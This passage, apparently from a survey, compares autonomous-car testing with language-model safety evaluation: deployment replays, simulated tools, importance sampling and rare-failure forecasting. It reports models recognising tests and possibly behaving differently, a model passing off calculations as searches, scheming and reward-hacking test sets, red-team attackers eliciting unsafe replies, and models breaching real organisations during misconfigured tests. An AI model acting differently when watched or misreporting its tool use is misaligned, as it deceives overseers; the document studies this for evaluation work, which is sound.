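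The search varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The requirement was

$$G\,(\text{dist}(t) > 2.5\text{ m})$$

where the distance runs from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated it.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene on the test track and another half day for about 25 runs. The researchers therefore chose seven cases: two failures, three "marginal" passes that lay close to failures in the search space, and two passes surrounded by other passes.

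| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
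| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes held in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). This is good evidence that simulation helps to choose track tests, but the samples are small. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true recurrence rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

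The one false pass, a near miss, came from a marginal case with a larger simulated distance than one of the "safe" cases. Its position near other failures in the search space was a better warning than its own score. A tester of language models could similarly reword a message that the model handled well and check whether the new versions fail.

A pass rate of 93.3% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because passes far outnumber failures. Applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, these rates would give about 16 unsafe runs among the simulated failures and about 85 among the passes. The estimate of 85 is probably much too high, since ten of the 15 runs behind it came from the marginal cases, which the researchers had picked because they lay close to failures. But even a low rate of false passes can leave more unsafe cases among the passes than among the failures.

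Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of mismatch. GPS error may have slightly shifted the car's starting position, and the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one. Apollo also ran on different hardware in the car, which changes its timing. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started it when a countdown ended.

To separate errors in carrying out the tests from errors in the simulator, the researchers took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. The researchers compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in position or time. Real and simulated runs differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds,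 while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

They also replayed the six unsafe track runs to see what had gone wrong. They attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planning software switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

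### Rendered images and unrepeatable simulators

The track study could not isolate the effect of rendered sensor data. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) isolated that effect in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and a system that uses lidar to locate obstacles and separate software to plan a path. Besides real and fully simulated runs, they used *mixed reality*, in which a computer inserts rendered objects into a real car's sensor data as it drives.

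| System and course | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation gave false alarms on the first course and false passes on the next two. On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting. The exact match between the real and mixed-reality counts is partly due to luck, since there were so few runs, but the mixed-reality paths were also much closer to the real ones than the simulated paths were.

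For the lidar system, the researchers then gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The real car completed all eight runs, so the four failures had come from perception, and the simulator's clean lidar data had hidden them. In another test, a real car drove with entirely simulated sensor data. The camera system still failed all five runs on the course with the bend, as it had in full simulation, so using a real car did not help while the images were artificial.

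Some simulators also give different results when the same test is rerun. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran the scenarios of a standard benchmark in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The verdict changed between runs in 43.6% of them, although the scenario and the driving system stayed the same. Verdicts on the rule against hitting other vehicles were among the most affected. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, the verdict changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two simulators ran different driving systems, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that unrepeatable results are avoidable in at least some simulators.

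One likely source of variation between runs is the game engine underneath CARLA, which does many calculations in parallel without guaranteeing their order. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of one CARLA test with the same random seed produced two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. The collision was therefore repeatable, but a search guided by the driving score would have received two very different scores for the same input.

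This weakens methods such as adaptive stress testing with seeds, which assume that replaying a seed recreates the run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test on two simulators during the search and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This should remove many accidental failures, but it would not have exposed the lidar failures in the model-car study if the second simulator's lidar data had been as clean as the first's.

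### Replayed conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation has something in common with mixed reality, because it replaces only the last reply in a real conversation. The extra replay in which Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment served the same purpose as Fremont and colleagues' repeated simulations. With r(X→Y) for the rate when model X answers conversations from model Y, and r(X) for X's rate in use, the ratio of forecast to reality splits into two factors:

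$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}\times\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}$$

The first factor measures the effect of the replay conditions, and the second measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. These effects can cancel. If the replay halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast is exactly right even though both parts of the method are wrong. An accurate forecast for one release is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it seems.

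The largest errors came from the first factor. For calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation in the browser as a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 21 times higher, and it rose steeply when the forecast had predicted a steep fall. The older conversations explain at most about a 2.5-fold difference, so the replay conditions must have suppressed this behaviour at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect such errors arose mainly because their replays generated text through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, which they say they have since fixed.

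Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that auditing a simulated deployment of that model would have caught it before release. This is one fairly common behaviour, examined after the fact, but it suggests that a replay can help discover a failure even when it estimates the frequency poorly.

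### Simulated tools and live tools

Replays are harder when the model is an agent that uses tools, because a tool's response depends on the state of things outside the conversation. If the agent asks for the contents of a file, the tester has to supply the file as it was at that point in the original run. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and some of them change what later calls return.

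Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent Codex. Another language model, the *tool simulator*, wrote the responses that the tools would have given. The researchers supplied it with four kinds of context:

- the original conversation, with the tool responses that the earlier model had received
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
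- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the added context and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of context, almost the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

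That is a large improvement, but only against this judge. The tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, so it may share the judge's blind spots. The researchers did try to make the test hard by improving the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. An ending that looks real can still lead to the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so they compared the rates too. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, most kinds of misbehaviour occurred at rates similar to those in the real data.

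The original conversation helps the simulator least when the new model acts differently from the old one. If the old model read a file and the new one tries to delete it, the record contains no response to copy. The simulator therefore has to guess most when the new model misbehaves in unfamiliar ways.

A developer could avoid the guessing by letting the new model use real tools, but then the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict, such as leaking private data or damaging a system. Fremont and colleagues solved a milder version of this problem by using a real car and a dummy pedestrian. Someone testing an agent can likewise provide a dummy inbox or a copy of a database, but each replacement makes the environment slightly less realistic.

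The boundary between test environments and deployed systems can also fail by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Testers who intend to use only dummy systems must therefore check before the first run that the agent cannot reach real ones.

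### Models that recognise a test

Results from a test track mislead engineers when the track differs from a road in a way that affects the car. A language model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and change its behaviour as a result. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Share of cases in which | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
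|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's own reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The copy also labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from ordinary coding and mathematics tests as tests, relying mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The 5.4% in real use seems to come largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

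The first two rows have very different implications. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise a test, and behaves perfectly when it does. If it recognises a share q of its tests, the tester measures

$$r_{\text{test}}=(1-q)\,r$$

If q is 26.8%, the true rate is about 1.4 times the measured rate, which a developer could tolerate. At 99.99%, the true rate is 10,000 times the measured rate, and a clean result means almost nothing. The real value of q is probably in between, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but a model that recognises a test when asked won't necessarily consider the question during the task.

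The 26.8% also comes almost entirely from one set of scenarios about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which made up more than half of the scheming tests. The model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of cases in that set, but in fewer than 5% of cases in most of the other sets, and often in none. Developers should therefore measure awareness separately for each set of scenarios.

Replays come close to real use because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues did not test an automated attack search, so the rates for searches like GPT-Red are unknown. Models may easily recognise some attacks as artificial. A failure on such an attack would still count, because the model misbehaved despite the signs, although it might have treated the scene as fiction. A pass would be harder to trust, for the reason in the formula.

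### Failures found on another model

Developers often want to reuse failures, for example by testing a new model on inputs that broke an old one. Hardy and colleagues tested whether their trained attackers could also provoke unsafe replies from models that the attackers had not been trained against. The table shows the mean probability that a reply was unsafe, as estimated by the safety classifier.

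| Attacker trained against | Same model as target | Three other models as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| TinyLlama | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The attackers did about as well against unfamiliar models as against the ones they had trained on. They wrote new messages for each target, so this result doesn't show whether particular messages transfer. Each attacker was a tuned copy of the model it trained against. The researchers suspect that the Mistral attacker was the strongest because Mistral's developers had not filtered unsafe text from its training data. All the targets were small models without safety tuning, so a provocative message is likely to work on any of them.

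Models with safety training differ more from one another. OpenAI found that attacks from an early version of GPT-Red worked on one target and failed on others. Failures can also be specific to one driving system. In the unfamiliar room, the camera system failed every real run and the lidar system failed none, because the new background affected only the camera images.

The study by Williams and colleagues includes results for a newer model, GPT-5.4, on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had earlier led a model to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to between 0% and 21% of them, depending on the category. Most of the prompts therefore no longer elicited unsafe answers, at least in the replies that OpenAI sampled.

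This progress did not reliably carry over to real use. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The stored prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and deployment simulation did so in 12.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate: unsafe answers to stored prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
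| Hate: cases per 100,000 replies in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism: unsafe answers to stored prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extremism: cases per 100,000 replies in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, hateful answers to the stored prompts fell by almost two thirds, but the rate of hateful answers in actual use was no lower. Training may have fixed the answers to the stored prompts and others like them without fixing whatever still produced hateful replies elsewhere. For extremism, all four models passed every stored prompt, while the rate in actual use rose and fell. The counts behind that rate are small, but a developer cannot use a test that all four models pass to determine which is safer.

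## Why search results are not risk estimates

A test that finds no failures, like the one on extremism, can miss failures that occur in use. When a search does find failures, its *hit rate*, the share of attempts that end in a failure, can be thousands of times higher than the failure rate in use. A developer can't tell how much higher from the hit rate alone.

### What a hit rate depends on

The hit rate changes with the length of the search, the attacker and the judge's definition of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give examples of all three in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%.

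A larger query budget tends to raise the result because adding queries to a batch can raise its highest elicitation probability but never lower it. The result also depends on the attacker model. In one example comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet did better when both wrote the same number of queries, but Haiku could write ten times as many with the same compute, and its best query then beat Sonnet's.

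The measured probability also depended on the definition of success. To test for dangerous instructions, the researchers could measure the probability of a specific sentence, of a key word within that sentence, or of the key word appearing anywhere in the reply. The probabilities were higher for the key word than for the whole sentence. The judge's mistakes change the results further, as with the four judges whose success rates for identical replies ranged from 3% to 53%.

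### Reweighting a skewed sample

Engineers can correct for a search that looks in unusual places if they know how unusual those places are. The method is *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a *proposal distribution* q, which favours failures, instead of the input distribution p. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less often the input occurs in reality:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{x\text{ fails}\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x\text{ fails}\}\right]$$

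The fraction p(x)/q(x) is the *weight*. If the tester samples a condition 5,000 times as often as it occurs, each failure found under that condition has a weight of 1/5,000.

Suppose a car meets a bicycle in fog in 0.01% of its encounters and fails in 80% of those. A tester does 1,000 runs and includes the fog in half of them.

| Condition | Probability on the road | Share of test runs | Weight | Failures |
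|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle in fog | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 400 of 500 |
| Clear weather | 0.9989 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 of 500 |

The hit rate is 40%. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{400\times 0.0002}{1000}=0.00008$$

which is exactly the contribution of the fog, 0.0001 × 0.8. Random variation in the number of failures would move this estimate by about 4%. To get the same precision from ordinary encounters, the tester would need roughly 8 million runs.

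The probabilities in the table add up to 0.999 because the tester left out low sun on a wet road. This condition occurs in 0.001 of encounters, and the car fails in half of them, so it adds 0.0005 to the failure probability. The true failure probability is 0.00058, about seven times the estimate of 0.00008. The tester could not detect the error from the test results, and repeating the 1,000 runs would again give an answer close to 0.00008.

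Giving the missing condition a tiny share of the runs doesn't help much. If one run in 10,000 has low sun on a wet road, each failure in those conditions has a weight of 10. About 95% of such tests would contain no failure of this type and would still give an estimate of 0.00008. Most of the others would contain one, which would raise the estimate to about 0.01, 17 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer usually does only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even while the search is finding more failures.

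The weights also magnify mistakes by the judge. A single false alarm among the 500 runs in clear weather would add 0.002 to the estimate, 25 times the contribution of all 400 real failures in the fog. Such mistakes are a much bigger concern when a classifier judges text than when a simulator measures the distance to a pedestrian.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues simulated human drivers cutting in ahead of an automated car. They modelled the cut-ins using recordings from a large road trial in Michigan, then used an algorithm to choose how far to skew the model towards dangerous ones. They weighted the resulting conflicts, crashes and injuries back to their natural frequency. This required 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving. The study covers one type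 of crash and a simple software model of an automated car, and the accuracy of its crash rate depends on the model of how people change lanes.

### Probabilities for prompts and for replies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. This requires both q, the probability that the attacker writes a message, and p, the probability that the message occurs in real use. An attacker that is itself a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, so q is often available. It is harder to get p, because a log of real conversations contains samples from p but doesn't give the probability of a message that isn't in the log.

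A developer could fit a language model to users' messages and use its probabilities for p, but small errors would multiply across words. If the fitted probability of each word is 10% too high, the probability of a 50-word message is too high by a factor of 117, and the weight is wrong by the same factor.

The situation is much better for replies, because the target model's own probabilities are the correct p. For a given query, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the target model's internal activations to get an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. It samples replies from the unsafe version and weights each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. For example, if the unsafe version writes a harmful reply 2% of the time and the original writes it 0.0002% of the time, the reply gets a weight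 of 0.0001. Under-coverage is still possible, since the original may give kinds of harmful replies that the unsafe version rarely gives.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses at intervals and uses signals inside the model to move computing time towards the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event.

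All of these methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. To get the risk in use, a developer has to average over the prompts that people send:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{user}}}\big[\Pr(\text{harmful reply}\mid x)\big]$$

Replaying real conversations would supply the prompts, and importance sampling could then estimate the small probability of failure on each. This would catch a failure that happens once in a million replies to a common question, but miss one that happens every time on a question too rare to be in the sample.

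### Tests with a known answer

An estimate of a very rare event's probability is hard to check, because checking it takes the enormous number of runs that the method is supposed to save. Wu and Hilton got around this by using language models of one, two and four layers, small enough to run billions of times. The inputs were random strings, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, with every token drawn independently, so p was known exactly. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely next token.

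*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. For each kind of input string, it picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs per target. With that few runs, random sampling would almost never have produced the target.

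Two of the methods were importance samplers. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) raises the probability of tokens that push the model towards the target, treating each position separately. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS from an optimiser other researchers had built to jailbreak models.

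*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) estimates the probability of a target token without searching for failing inputs. It records the model's internal activations on 65,000 ordinary inputs, splits each record into two components and combines every value of one component with every value of the other. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two components are independent.

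The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. The constant guess is the best single number for all targets.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its typical error was a factor of 5, which is large for a four-layer model with a perfectly known input distribution. These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in real use, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not have. They made this adjustment before scoring, partly because many estimates were zero, where their main score is undefined.

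*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. The importance samplers often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. QLD's estimates did not fall to zero, but they tended to be too high, most of all for the rarest events.

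They also introduced a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step. Their version works on the model's internal activations instead of its text, so it doesn't need a failing input or that input's probability. It does need a distribution fitted to the activations, and where that distribution had the wrong tails, as with the hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low.

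The best method depended on the score. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's original score is of this second type. It penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4 points. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a developer should choose the estimator according to which error would do more harm. An estimator that overestimates might be better for an audit for catastrophic failures.

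Search-based estimators cannot estimate the probability of some events. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. Their experiments also differ greatly from chatbot use, where dangerous behaviour takes many words and users don't pick each word independently.

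### Forecasting from the strongest queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead of using weights. A developer tests a few hundred queries and uses the highest elicitation probabilities to forecast the maximum among many more queries of the same kind.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers assume that, for large n,

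$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten strongest queries in the test. With invented numbers, suppose that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top query in 1,000 has 0.0001. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. For the top query in 10,000 it would be −2.7, a probability of 0.2%, and for the top query in 100,000 it would be −1.8, or 1.7%. A test in which no query ever succeeded can therefore warn of one that will.

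The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With one reply to each of n queries, it is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 0.001%, the result is 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, on two Claude models and the base models behind them. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the sample instead of only the strongest ones. The table converts each method's average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor.

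| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 50, so a minority of forecasts missed by far more. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. For safety, it is better to overestimate the highest probability than to underestimate it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

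Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or key word, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling replies. In a smaller test that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Another test examined system prompts that might lead a model to seek power or avoid shutdown. It used only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that the answers may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

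The largest assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Here both came from one attacker model with one set of instructions. The forecast therefore estimates what would happen if this attacker sent 100 times as many queries, and a different attacker, or ordinary users, would need a separate forecast. The fit also depends on just ten points, and Jones and colleagues gave no margin of error. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and though they think the method could extend to billions of queries, they lacked the resources to check.

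### Lower bounds

A developer who can't estimate the failure rate may still be able to establish a minimum for it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has proposed the *propensity bound* (PRBO) for this purpose. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, it gives a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a criterion written in plain language.

The basic idea of such a bound fits the formula for importance sampling. Suppose that a sampler q writes only replies that show the behaviour, and p is the target model's own probability for each reply. Then, for any such q,

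$$\log \Pr(\text{behaviour})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

A poor sampler weakens the lower bound on how often the target misbehaves, but the bound remains valid. Suppose the target writes one harmful reply with probability 0.0009 and another with probability 0.0001, so it misbehaves at least 0.1% of the time. If the sampler writes both equally often, the bound is 0.06%. If it writes them in the target's proportions, nine to one, the bound rises to 0.1%.

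This makes lower bounds more robust than estimates when the search misses failures. The 0.00008 in the fog example was a bad estimate of the car's failure probability but, sampling error aside, a valid lower bound on it. A low bound is not evidence of safety, because the sampler may just have been bad at finding failures.

Transluce trains attackers by reinforcement learning, with the bound as the reward, to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. This reward helps because the behaviour may be so rare that the attacker would never see a success through ordinary sampling. The attackers succeeded against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Among other things, they found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The bound shows that this worrying result is more than a fluke of one reply, but it does not measure how many users send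 such prompts.

### Stored prompts against replayed traffic

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" resemble the output of a successful search, so comparing them with replayed traffic directly tests how well search results predict real rates. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of the 13 large changes in real rates, while replayed traffic correctly predicted 12.

The gap is somewhat less dramatic without the extremism results, which account for three of the stored prompts' six misses. The prompts predicted no change at all in those three cases. In the other 10, the stored prompts were right seven times and replay nine times. Across all 13 cases, replay was right whenever the stored prompts were. For the 14 smaller changes, however, the stored prompts were right nine times and replay eight, so neither did much better than chance.

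Williams and colleagues also tried to turn the stored prompts into rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line relating the share of unsafe answers to the real rate for three earlier models, both on logarithmic scales, and read off a forecast for GPT-5.4. In cases per 100,000 replies, the results included:

| Forbidden content | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast from replay | Forecast from stored prompts |
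|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the stored prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate near zero, but the real rate had hardly changed. A line through three points is weak evidence in any case, though it happened to do better than replay for harassment.

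Replay gave the better forecast for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the stored-prompt forecasts after seeing the real results, and they say this test should not count as confirmation.

Replay did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The final result of this preregistered test was p = 0.66. An earlier analysis looked better, at p = 0.20, but it contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The overall score depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. Replay lost about as much on made-up facts as it gained on lying about tools, and its large error on calculator hacking made it worse on average.

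### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in any of these samples. Dorman and Gillman (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to see in testing will still happen regularly once enough people use a model. A developer whose test finds no failures still needs to know how much that result rules out.

If the true failure probability is P, the chance of no failure in N independent trials is (1 − P)^N. The largest P that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

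$$(1-P)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. The last column below shows how many failures a day the bound still allows for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability | Failures per day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
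| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 10 |

If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce that failure about ten times a day. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

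The bound also holds only if the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only 65% of them, the bound rises from 3/N to about 4.6/N. A single case is also unlikely to reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 samples of real use and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the audit rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 samples, a limit nearly seven times weaker than 3/N.

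If an attacker model makes 1,000 attempts and never succeeds, the developer can say that this attacker succeeds less than 0.3% of the time. The result puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the attempts were not sampled from the inputs the model receives in use. It is reassuring only to the extent that the attacker would have found the failures that users run into.

A skewed sample can support a stronger claim if the tester knows how common each condition is. In the crosswalk example, low sun accounted for 20,000 of 10 million encounters, or 0.2%. Suppose engineers repair that failure and test 1,000 random low-sun encounters without another failure. The car now fails in at most 0.3% of low-sun encounters, so low sun adds at most 0.0006% to the overall risk. Collecting 1,000 low-sun encounters through ordinary driving would have taken about 500,000 encounters in total.

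Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future replays, in which the developer oversamples conversations that are likely to go wrong and then corrects for the oversampling. This would make a one-in-10-million failure easier to find if it occurs in a type of conversation the developer already suspects. They add that, like ordinary replays, this approach could still miss failures that come with a model's new abilities.

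## Measuring coverage in driving scenarios and in open-ended text

A test that finds no failures on randomly sampled inputs puts an upper limit on the failure probability, but car engineers often have to decide when to stop testing without such a sample. For cases where the probabilities are unknown or failures are too rare to count, Corso and colleagues describe measuring how well the tests fill the space of possible inputs, which is a form of *coverage*.

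### Gaps and clusters among tests

Suppose a tester varies only the moment at which a pedestrian steps into the road, from 0 to 10 seconds after the start of a simulation, and has tried 1, 4 and 9 seconds. *Dispersion* is the distance from the most remote point in the space to its nearest test:

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{i}\; d(x,x_i)$$

Here x is any point in the space, the x_i are the tests, and d is the distance between two points. The point farthest from its nearest test can only be one of the two ends of the range or one of the two midpoints between neighbouring tests.

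| Point | Distance to the nearest test |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 |
| 2.5 seconds | 1.5 |
| 6.5 seconds | 2.5 |
| 10 seconds | 1 |

The dispersion is 2.5 seconds. Based on the table, the best place for a fourth test is at 6.5 seconds, which lowers the dispersion to 1.5 seconds.

*Star discrepancy* measures how unevenly the tests are spread. For a set of tests V and a region B of the whole space X, the discrepancy is the region's share of the tests minus its share of the volume:

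$$D(V,B)=\frac{|V\cap B|}{|V|}-\frac{\text{vol}(B)}{\text{vol}(X)}$$

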